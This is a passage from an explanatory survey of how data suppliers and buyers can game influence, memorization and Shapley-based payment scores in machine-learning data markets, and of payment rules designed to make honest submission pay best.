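| Handwritten digits (MNIST), larger neural network | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| Photos (CIFAR-10), ResNet-18 | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| Shakespeare's text, very small language model | TRAK | not tested | 263% |

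Data Shapley applies the Shapley formula to single examples, and TRAK is a faster method related to influence functions. The Shadow Attack still raised the supplier's pay to 206% of the honest amount when the supplier's imitation models were smaller than the buyer's ResNet-18. The lowest result in any test was 162%, for the same attack on the photos with a larger training set. For two of the Shadow Attack percentages, the published pay shares imply slightly higher figures (487% instead of 456%, and 224% instead of 217%), but this doesn't change the conclusion.

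From a budget of $100,000, the 100 images in the first row would have earned $980 unaltered and $6,310 after the Outlier Attack. Random changes of the same size barely affected pay in two tests and raised it by about a third in another, so most of the gain came from choosing the changes carefully.

Some of the other gains were much larger. With 60,000 small photos, the Outlier Attack raised pay to 622% of what the honest data earned, and the Shadow Attack raised it to 2,011%. One test reached 3,100%, but the honest data in that test earned 0.02% of the budget, so the altered data earned only 0.62%.

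Two changes by the buyer failed to stop the attacks. Gains ranged from 211% to 823% when the buyer also trained on cropped and distorted versions of every image, and from 206% to 836% when it paid only for test items that the finished model got right.

The attacks depend on the buyer keeping most of its data from one round to the next. For simple models with a single best solution, the researchers prove that altering *k* of *n* examples shifts the influence scores by an amount roughly proportional to *k*/*n*. A supplier with 100 of the 11,000 examples can therefore use the old model to learn what will score well on the new one.

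The researchers measured pay but not the accuracy of the resulting models, so their results show that a supplier can collect money it hasn't earned, but not whether the buyer also gets a worse model.

### Later attacks on other scores

A buyer can also pay for memorization, a score that doesn't need a test set:

memorization = P(model gets the example right after training on it) − P(model gets it right without training on it)

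Unusual examples get high memorization scores because the model could not have worked out their labels from the rest of the data. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers sellers who alter only their own images and don't know which version of the score the buyer uses. On three image datasets, the average score before alteration was between 0.01 and 0.23. When sellers altered ten images, their average score rose by 0.43 to 0.62, and the model's accuracy did not fall significantly. When sellers altered 1,000 images, the average rose by only 0.09 to 0.20, presumably because the altered images no longer stood out as much.

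These images look obviously strange, unlike those in the earlier attacks. Do and colleagues reply that inspection by eye doesn't scale to large datasets and that people are poor judges of which images help a model. Both points are fair, but a buyer who looked at even a small sample would probably ask the seller to explain the images.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals, for example, might each train the model on patient records on their own computers and send in only the resulting changes to the model. The lowest-scoring of ten participants added small batches of artificial images, mainly of categories missing from its own data. In nine tests, it rose from last place to between second and seventh. When the researchers adapted the Shadow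 and Outlier Attacks to this setting, both worked less well.

It is debatable whether all of this is gaming. The shared model's accuracy changed by less than three points in six of the nine tests, fell by about four in two, and rose by seven in the other. If artificial examples of a missing category improve the model that much, the participant has arguably earned some of the extra credit.

### When the buyer or its contractor cheats

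Whoever trains the model and calculates the influence scores can manipulate the scores without changing the data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes two reasons to do so. The first is money, since whoever calculates the scores could collude with a vendor to raise the score of data the vendor already has. A vendor may prefer this because new data is hard to collect and some data, such as DNA records, can't be altered. The second is to make a later model less fair, which is possible because some developers use influence scores to weight training examples so as to reduce bias.

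To test the first kind of manipulation, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on three sets of images. They picked a training image at random and looked for a slightly different classifier under which that image would rank as the most influential. They succeeded for 64 to 88% of the images while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. When they allowed larger losses, the success rate rose to between 85 and 94%. Simply giving the chosen image more weight in training never moved it to first place.

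Not every score can be manipulated this way. The researchers prove that, for any cut-off *k*, there are datasets containing an example that no classifier of this type would place among the *k* most influential, but the proof doesn't show how common such examples are. In the experiments, images in the middle of the original ranking were harder to move to the top than those near either end.

Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences. The trainer could provide a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed training procedure, though the proof would add computation. An auditor could also check whether the model has reached a minimum of its training error, as the influence formula assumes. That check suits linear classifiers better than large language models, since developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches that point.

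*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports their claims. A dishonest buyer might be able to do this without altering the model. A contract that names the method in advance would prevent this, but would also bind both sides to it even if someone later found a way to game it.

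### Writing data to match the buyer's test

A supplier who can guess what is in the buyer's test set can choose examples to exploit it, without needing to make hidden changes to the data. Burnat and Davidson list such selection as a form of manipulation, but they did not test it in their simulated market.

Suppose a buyer has a test of 1,000 chemistry questions, and a vendor's data raises the model's score from 60% to 68%. The buyer then writes 1,000 new questions of the same kind. If the model gets 67% of these right, the vendor has provided a good service, even if it studied the original test closely. If the model gets only 61% right, about seven of the eight points came from material that helps only with the original questions, such as reworded copies of them with the answers.

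A vendor that tailors its data to the test serves the buyer well when the test represents what the buyer needs and the model also improves on questions the vendor could not have seen. For example, a developer that finds its model weak at chemistry and orders chemistry data wants the vendor to target that weakness. Telling vendors what the test covers helps them do this, but it also makes gaming easier.

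New questions won't expose the problem if the whole test is too narrow. For example, if every test question is multiple choice but the chatbot's users ask open-ended questions, a vendor could turn ordinary chemistry problems into multiple-choice questions and raise the score on both the old and new test questions without improving the answers that users see.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that attribution can reward this kind of conversion. They wrote the questions from five well-known tests in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four options, and structured text. They measured how similar the gradients were on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Different tests in the same format scored about 0.4, while the same test in two very different formats scored about 0. The pattern held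 in language models from several families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

Format also affected which examples LESS, an existing selection method, chose from a pool of 270,000. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the chosen data as in the pool. A supplier paid by such a score could raise it knowing only the test's format, which is often public. But Kim and colleagues also note that data in the right format often does raise test scores. If the buyer's customers want answers in that format, the data is useful to the buyer.

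With many suppliers, some data will fit the test by luck, so a buyer can overpay even when nobody is gaming the score. *DAVED* (2024) reports that scoring data on a test set overfits, particularly when the set is small, and that some valuation methods choose worse data than random selection would. It also proves that choosing data by such scores can be as bad as discarding all the purchased data and training on the test set alone.

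### From small models to chatbots

The attack studies mostly used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. The language model in the Shakespeare test had four layers and worked one character at a time. The attack could replace up to 15 characters in a 64-character passage, and a spell checker would probably catch that many changes. A supplier could make less obvious changes by replacing whole words or having a chatbot reword the text, but the researchers did not test this. The attack by Do and colleagues also worked in a small test on news articles with BERT, an older language model.

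Buyers can already calculate attribution scores for very large models, as described earlier. The bias towards outliers comes from the influence formula, so it probably affects scores for these models too. How much a supplier would gain by altering data is much less certain. Developers train chatbots in several stages on data from many sources, so a supplier would find it harder to predict how an altered example will score.

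Developers are also more likely to test a batch before ordering more, as described earlier, than to pay for data by attribution. Vendors can fit data to such a test more easily than they can hide changes in the data, and the evidence on answer formats comes from language models much closer to those in commercial use. Fitting data to the test is therefore probably the more pressing problem for buyers of chatbot data.

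### Defences and what they cost

Fresh test questions are the best defence against data written for a particular test, but a buyer needs a lot of them. In the chemistry example, the score was 68% on the old questions and 61% on the fresh ones. With 200 questions in each set, this gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error and could be luck, but with 1,000 in each it is more than three times its standard error. If a question costs $50 to write and check, each new set of 1,000 costs $50,000.

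Keeping the test set secret prevents suppliers from copying its questions. It is less effective against hidden changes to the data, because the suppliers in the Shadow and Outlier Attacks never saw the buyer's exact test set. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest suppliers to find out what the buyer needs.

*Data Measurements for Decentralized Data Markets* (2024) suggests using decoy requests in a market where sellers report how well their own data matches a buyer's request. The buyer sends several requests, only one of them real, and penalizes sellers who claim a good match with the fake ones. Each decoy requires another calculation, and a seller whose data really does cover many subjects could look dishonest.

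Buyers can also limit what suppliers learn about their scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a supplier who submits 20 equally good versions of a batch and keeps the highest-scoring one will gain about 0.9 points on average from luck alone. The buyer can prevent this by allowing only one submission, or by scoring the chosen version again in a new training run. But without detailed scores, an honest supplier can't learn which examples were useful or challenge a mistake. Hiding scores also would not have stopped the Outlier Attack, which needs only the model's answers, and a company that sells access to a chatbot can hardly hide those.

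Screening for outliers targets the bias directly. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) ranks training examples by self-influence, a measure of how unusual an example looks to the model. In a test on photos, checking the top 20% of the data found 94.1% of the wrong labels. At one minute per example, checking that share of a 100,000-example dataset would take a person about 333 hours. Altered examples with correct labels may also be harder to find than wrong labels. A buyer who deleted everything unusual would also lose examples of rare diseases and minority languages.

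In the study of shared training, Gao and colleagues tried a different kind of screening, a common defence against sabotage that removes contributions far from the others. It caught the dishonest participant in at most 2% of rounds, while picking one of the ten participants at random would have caught it in 10%. The attacker had deliberately kept its contributions similar to honest ones.

Li and colleagues also developed an attribution method that can guarantee that limited changes to the training data won't reverse which of two examples is more influential. For an image classifier, it gave this guarantee for 68.7% of pairs of examples, while the standard analysis gave it for none. However, the method counts changes in unusual directions as large, so the guarantee may not cover an alteration that makes an example stand out.

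The most general defence is to limit how much any single example can change the model. Do and colleagues consider one such limit, differential privacy. In its strictest form, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a small number chosen by the buyer. With ε at 0.1, a model that would get an example right 10% of the time without training on it can get it right at most about 11% of the time after training on it, so the example's memorization score is at most about 0.01. The limit is highest for examples that the model would get right about half the time without training on them, but even their scores can't exceed about 0.05, however the seller alters them.

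The same limit applies to honest examples, so a model trained this way can learn very little from a single record of a rare disease. The researchers' theory implies that a buyer who wants this protection must accept some loss of accuracy.

Delaying part of the payment gives the buyer time to see whether an improvement lasts on later tests and with real users. It is most useful against data that fits one test and nothing else. But if a buyer holds back half of a $10,000 payment for six months and the supplier borrows at 12% a year, the delay costs the supplier $300, which a large vendor can absorb more easily than a freelancer. Later results also depend on other data the developer has added since, so an honest supplier may lose money because of someone else's bad data.

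## Valuation rules meant to make honesty pay best

The defences so far make an existing score harder or less profitable to game. Some researchers have instead looked for payment rules under which a supplier earns most by submitting its real data unaltered. Such rules are hard to design because they must also pay more for better data, which a flat fee doesn't do.

### Cheating in the valuation runs

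*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies the kind of shared training described earlier, in which suppliers keep their data on their own computers. To measure how much each supplier contributed, the buyer asks them to retrain on many combinations of their data. It can't see whether a supplier uses the data it was asked to use in each run.

Take the earlier example in which A and B each have two equally useful batches. One batch improves the model by 4 points, two by 6, three by 7.2 and four by 8. The buyer calculates a Shapley value for each batch, so A and B earn 4 points each. B's pay is also a weighted sum over all the runs:

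B's value = Σ β(S) × v(S)

Here, v(S) is the improvement in the run that uses the batches in S, and β(S) is the weight of that run in B's pay. The weight is positive if B's share of the batches in the run is larger than its share of all the batches, and negative if it is smaller. B therefore wants runs with positive weight to go well and runs with negative weight to go badly.

Two runs combine both of A's batches with one of B's, and each has a weight of −1/6 in B's score. If B uses corrupted data in these runs and cuts the improvement in each from 7.2 points to zero, it gains 2.4 points. Two other runs use only one of B's batches, and each has a weight of +1/6. B can secretly use both batches in these runs, which gains it another 0.67 points. B now earns 7.07 points and A earns 0.93, although the final model is unchanged.

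Leave-one-out does even worse, because B still takes part in the runs that leave out one of its own batches. By sabotaging both of those runs, B raises its pay from 1.6 points to 16.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three suppliers who held 11 or 12 blocks of data between them. The table shows how much one cheating supplier's value rose.

| Rule | Apartment rents | Bank customers | Diabetes |
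|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Beta Shapley is a variant of Shapley with different weights. The leave-one-out percentages are so large partly because the honest values were close to zero. The attack can also lead the buyer to choose worse data. When the buyer used Shapley values to pick the two best blocks of rental data, the attack reduced the resulting model's accuracy from 89.9% to 83.5%.

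### How Truth-Shapley removes the incentive

Zheng and colleagues work out which weighted sums are safe from gaming. If a run uses only part of a supplier's data, its result must not affect that supplier's pay or the others' combined pay. If a run uses all of the supplier's data, a better result must never lower that supplier's pay or raise the others' combined pay. The proof assumes that each supplier expects its real data to produce the best model.

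Truth-Shapley meets this condition in two steps:

1. The buyer calculates a Shapley value for each supplier, using only runs in which every supplier contributes either all of its data or none.
2. It divides each supplier's value among that supplier's batches with a second Shapley calculation. A group of batches counts as worth whatever the supplier would have earned in the first step by contributing only those batches.

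In the example, B earns 4 points in the first step. It would have earned 2.6 with one batch, so each batch adds 2.6 points if it comes first and 1.4 if it comes second, for an average of 2. B could still sabotage the runs that use a single batch, but this would only move credit from one of its batches to the other.

A buyer who needs just one value per supplier can stop after the first step, which is the ordinary Shapley calculation. The weakness therefore comes from valuing parts of a supplier's data, not from Shapley's formula itself. Truth-Shapley fixes this weakness, but it may give different values to two equally useful batches from different suppliers. With three suppliers and four batches each, it takes 175 training runs, compared with 4,095 for the Shapley value of every batch, but the number still grows exponentially.

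The rule doesn't deter a supplier who wants to damage the final model. Suppliers can also still profit from using false names, because the rule pays each listed supplier an exact Shapley value. Burnat and Davidson describe overvaluation and false names as complementary ways to attack a score.

AI developers usually receive the data they buy and can do the retraining themselves, so this attack poses little risk to them. It matters more to hospitals or banks that can't share their records. For most buyers of chatbot data, the harder problem is a supplier who alters the data before handing it over.

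### Paying for information about other suppliers' data

*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) addresses that problem for a buyer with no test data. It applies the idea behind peer scores, paying for mutual information, to whole datasets. A supplier earns more if its data helps predict the other suppliers' data.

The rule treats each dataset as evidence about an unknown quantity θ. For two suppliers, the score is

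score = log Σ [p(θ | A's data) × p(θ | B's data) / p(θ)]

where p(θ) is the probability of each possible value of θ before anyone sees the data, and the sum runs over those values. With more suppliers, the buyer compares each one's data with everyone else's combined.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a new chatbot makes more factual errors than the old one, and considers yes and no equally likely. Supplier A's data implies an 80% chance of yes. If supplier B's data implies a 90% chance, both suppliers score log[(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.5], or 0.39. If it implies a 10% chance, both score −0.65. B's data favors the right answer 90% of the time, so A expects it to favor yes 74% of the time, for an average score of 0.120.

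Suppose A submits every example twice. The buyer's model treats the copies as new evidence and raises the chance of yes from 80% to 94%. A gains more when B agrees but loses much more when B doesn't, and its average falls to 0.077. If A instead withholds half of its evidence, so that the chance of yes is only 67%, its average also falls, to 0.094.

Chen, Shen and Zheng prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the datasets are related only through θ, everyone accepts the buyer's model and starting probabilities, and the buyer verifies identities so that each supplier submits one dataset. Lying then never pays more on average than honesty, and it pays less if the others' data is informative enough and the lie would change the buyer's conclusion about θ.

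The score can be negative, so the researchers rescale it:

payment = (budget / number of suppliers) × (score − lowest possible score) / (highest − lowest possible score)

This keeps payments between zero and a fixed limit, but makes them much less sensitive to quality. Suppose the budget is $1,000 per supplier, and the buyer allows for datasets that put the chance of yes anywhere from 1% to 99%. A's honest data then earns $858 on average. Someone who invents a dataset that favours neither answer scores zero but still earns $827. Chen, Shen and Zheng warn that people with no real data can make money this way, and can make more by using several fake accounts. They also say that more accurate data is not guaranteed to earn more.

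A related rule, proposed for buyers who collect data repeatedly, pays a day late and uses the next day's data as a comparison. It keeps payments bounded for any kind of data, but people can still be paid for invented data.

### Suppliers who share a source

All of this assumes that the other suppliers are honest. If A and B agree to submit invented data that puts the chance of yes at 99%, each scores 0.67, more than five times the honest average. The buyer would also become almost certain of an answer that nobody had checked.

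As with annotators' labels, suppliers who use the same chatbot can get this result without agreeing to. Their datasets will share the chatbot's mistakes, which breaks the condition that the data be related only through θ. Suppose eight of ten suppliers do this, and the chatbot's data strongly favours one answer regardless of the truth. Each of the eight scores about 0.68, while an honest supplier with A's quality of evidence averages −0.22. A lone chatbot user among honest suppliers would average −0.48 when compared with B. AI-generated data of this kind therefore scores badly when it is rare and well when it is common.

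### Comparing the data with a hidden test

A buyer with its own test data can put it in place of the other suppliers' data, so that suppliers gain nothing by agreeing with one another. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, show how to calculate the score:

score = log [p(η | D) × p(η | T) / (p(η) × p(η | D and T))]

Here, D is the supplier's dataset, T is the test data and η is any one setting of the model's parameters. The buyer trains a model on D, another on T and a third on both, and looks up the probability each assigns to η. If T is B's data from the example, the chance of yes given both datasets is 97.3%. The score is log[0.8 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.973)], which is 0.39 again.

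On average, a supplier can't raise this score by changing its dataset unless the change adds information. For example, it can't expect to gain by deleting examples to make the dataset resemble the test data, or by adding examples written by an AI model trained on the same dataset. AI-written examples from another source can add information, and the dataset may then deserve a higher score.

In a test with photos of planes and cars, removing wrongly labelled photos raised both the score and the model's accuracy. When the researchers then removed photos to match the test set's mix of image distortions, accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, but the score fell by 4.7. They found the same pattern in two other image collections.

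They also tried three ways of choosing 5,000 comparisons from a preference dataset:

| Selection | Score | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on Reddit users' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 40.97 | 92.16% | 57.60% |
| Random | 40.49 | 92.24% | 57.48% |
| Repetitive | 25.80 | 92.61% | 57.12% |

The score ranked the selections in the same order as accuracy on the Reddit data, while ordinary test accuracy ranked them in the reverse order. But the accuracy differences are at most half a percentage point, so this is weak evidence that the score predicts how well a reward model will work on new kinds of data. The score can also fail when the datasets are too small to train a useful model, or so large that the buyer's samples overlap.

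Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, use the same kind of score to value a group of suppliers, then calculate Shapley values from it. This addresses their objection that the peer version can pay two suppliers equally even if one has much better data. In the example, A and B always receive the same score, although B's evidence is stronger.

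Honesty remains the best choice because a supplier can change only the scores of the groups it joins. If the other suppliers are honest and nobody has seen the test data, submitting its real dataset gives each of those groups the highest expected score. This also maximizes the supplier's expected Shapley value, which is a weighted sum of the differences between each group's score with the supplier and without it.

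A rule can combine Shapley's kind of fairness with an incentive for honesty, but only under demanding conditions. The proof covers Bayesian models, which assign a probability to every possible setting of their parameters. It assumes that everyone agrees on the model and that each supplier submits one dataset under one name. Sim and colleagues leave other models, including chatbots, to future work.

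### Comparing the data's distribution

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that needs neither test data nor agreed starting probabilities. The buyer picks one example at random from the other suppliers' data and measures a feature such as its length. If 60% of the others' remaining examples are shorter than the chosen one but only 55% of the supplier's are, the penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025. For text and images, the buyer averages the penalties over hundreds of features that a neural network calculates.

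In the practical version, the buyer mixes some of the others' data into the supplier's before comparing. If the others are honest, no lie can reduce the average penalty by more than

¼ × (1/m + 1/k)

where m is the number of examples in the mixed set and k is the number in the comparison set. With 1,000 examples in each, this is 0.0005. Honest suppliers also receive smaller average penalties for submitting more data.

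In one test, a supplier doubled its 2,500 real sentences by adding fakes from a small Llama model, and its average penalty rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Fake flower photos also raised the penalty. Simpler methods, including one that compares only averages, also worked in these tests. But in simulations with yes-or-no data, a supplier could lower its penalty under each simpler method by adding some kind of invented data.

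Only one supplier cheated in these tests. If every supplier used the same model to generate fake data, their data would match and the penalties would be small. The theory also assumes that all suppliers draw from the same distribution, so a supplier with honest data in a rare language could appear to be cheating.

### A market for a single average

Comparing averages does work for one narrow task. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a market where buyers want the average of some quantity. Suppliers pay to take measurements, whose random errors follow a bell curve of known width.

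A broker asks the cheapest supplier for almost all the measurements and the second cheapest for just one. It covers their expected costs, divides the remaining revenue, and adjusts each payment by

d × (σ²/N₁ + σ²/N₂) − d × (difference between the two averages)²

where σ² is the variance of a measurement, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers requested. If both suppliers are honest, the adjustment averages zero. The broker sets d at cN²/σ², where N is the number it requested from that supplier and c is the cost of each measurement.

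Suppose the broker asks the first supplier for 100 measurements, which cost the supplier $1 each to take. If the supplier takes n measurements and invents the rest around the same average, it loses an expected $10,000/n in penalties for the random error in that average. Taking all 100 measurements therefore costs it an expected $200, half for the measurements and half in penalties. Taking only 50 costs an expected $250, because the supplier saves $50 on measurements but loses another $100 in penalties. Taking 200 also costs an expected $250.

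Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that a rule can make honest work the best choice regardless of what others do only if it asks for no data. If nobody else collects anything, a supplier can invent measurements without risk of contradiction. They also prove that any honest equilibrium must waste at least the difference between the two lowest costs per measurement. Their market wastes exactly that much, and the buyers' payments cover all payments to suppliers.

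The payments are extremely risky, though. In the example, the first supplier's adjustment has a standard deviation of about $14,000, for work that costs $100, because it depends on the second supplier's single measurement. If two suppliers had equal costs, each could take 50 measurements, which would reduce the standard deviation to about $141. Collusion is also very profitable. If the original two suppliers invent the same average, the first collects $10,100 more than it would expect for honest work.

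The broker must also know everyone's costs. The researchers expect similar rules to work for other simple tasks, but the second supplier may need to provide more data as the model gains parameters. One measurement would be a weak check for a chatbot with billions of parameters.

### How the rules compare

Combining two valuation rules doesn't necessarily preserve the guarantees of both. For example, a buyer could group near-identical datasets, as in Burnat and Davidson's quotient method, and then apply Sim and colleagues' rule to the groups. But the buyer may group the data wrongly, and Sim and colleagues' proof doesn't cover suppliers who use several names.

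| Rule | Main assumptions | Gaming it stops | Gaming it leaves open | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Shapley | Suppliers expect their real data to give the best model | Cheating in valuation runs | False names, sabotage of the final model | Equal pay for equal batches from different suppliers; many training runs |
| Quotient Shapley | Buyer can recognise related data | Copies under extra names | Splitting without copies, cheating in valuation runs | Exact Shapley pay for each name |
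| Mutual information with other suppliers' data | Agreed model, honest peers, verified identities | Alterations that would change the buyer's conclusion | Collusion, a shared AI source, paid fakes | Close link between pay and quality |
| Shapley with a hidden test | Agreed Bayesian model, secret test, honest peers | Altering data to raise the score | False names, a leaked test | Use with ordinary neural networks; many evaluations |
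| Comparing distributions | Honest peers with the same kind of data | Most gains from one supplier's fakes | Collusion, a shared AI source | Fair pay for unusual data |
| Market for an average | Bell-curve errors, known costs, an honest second supplier | Inventing or skipping measurements | Collusion | Predictable pay |
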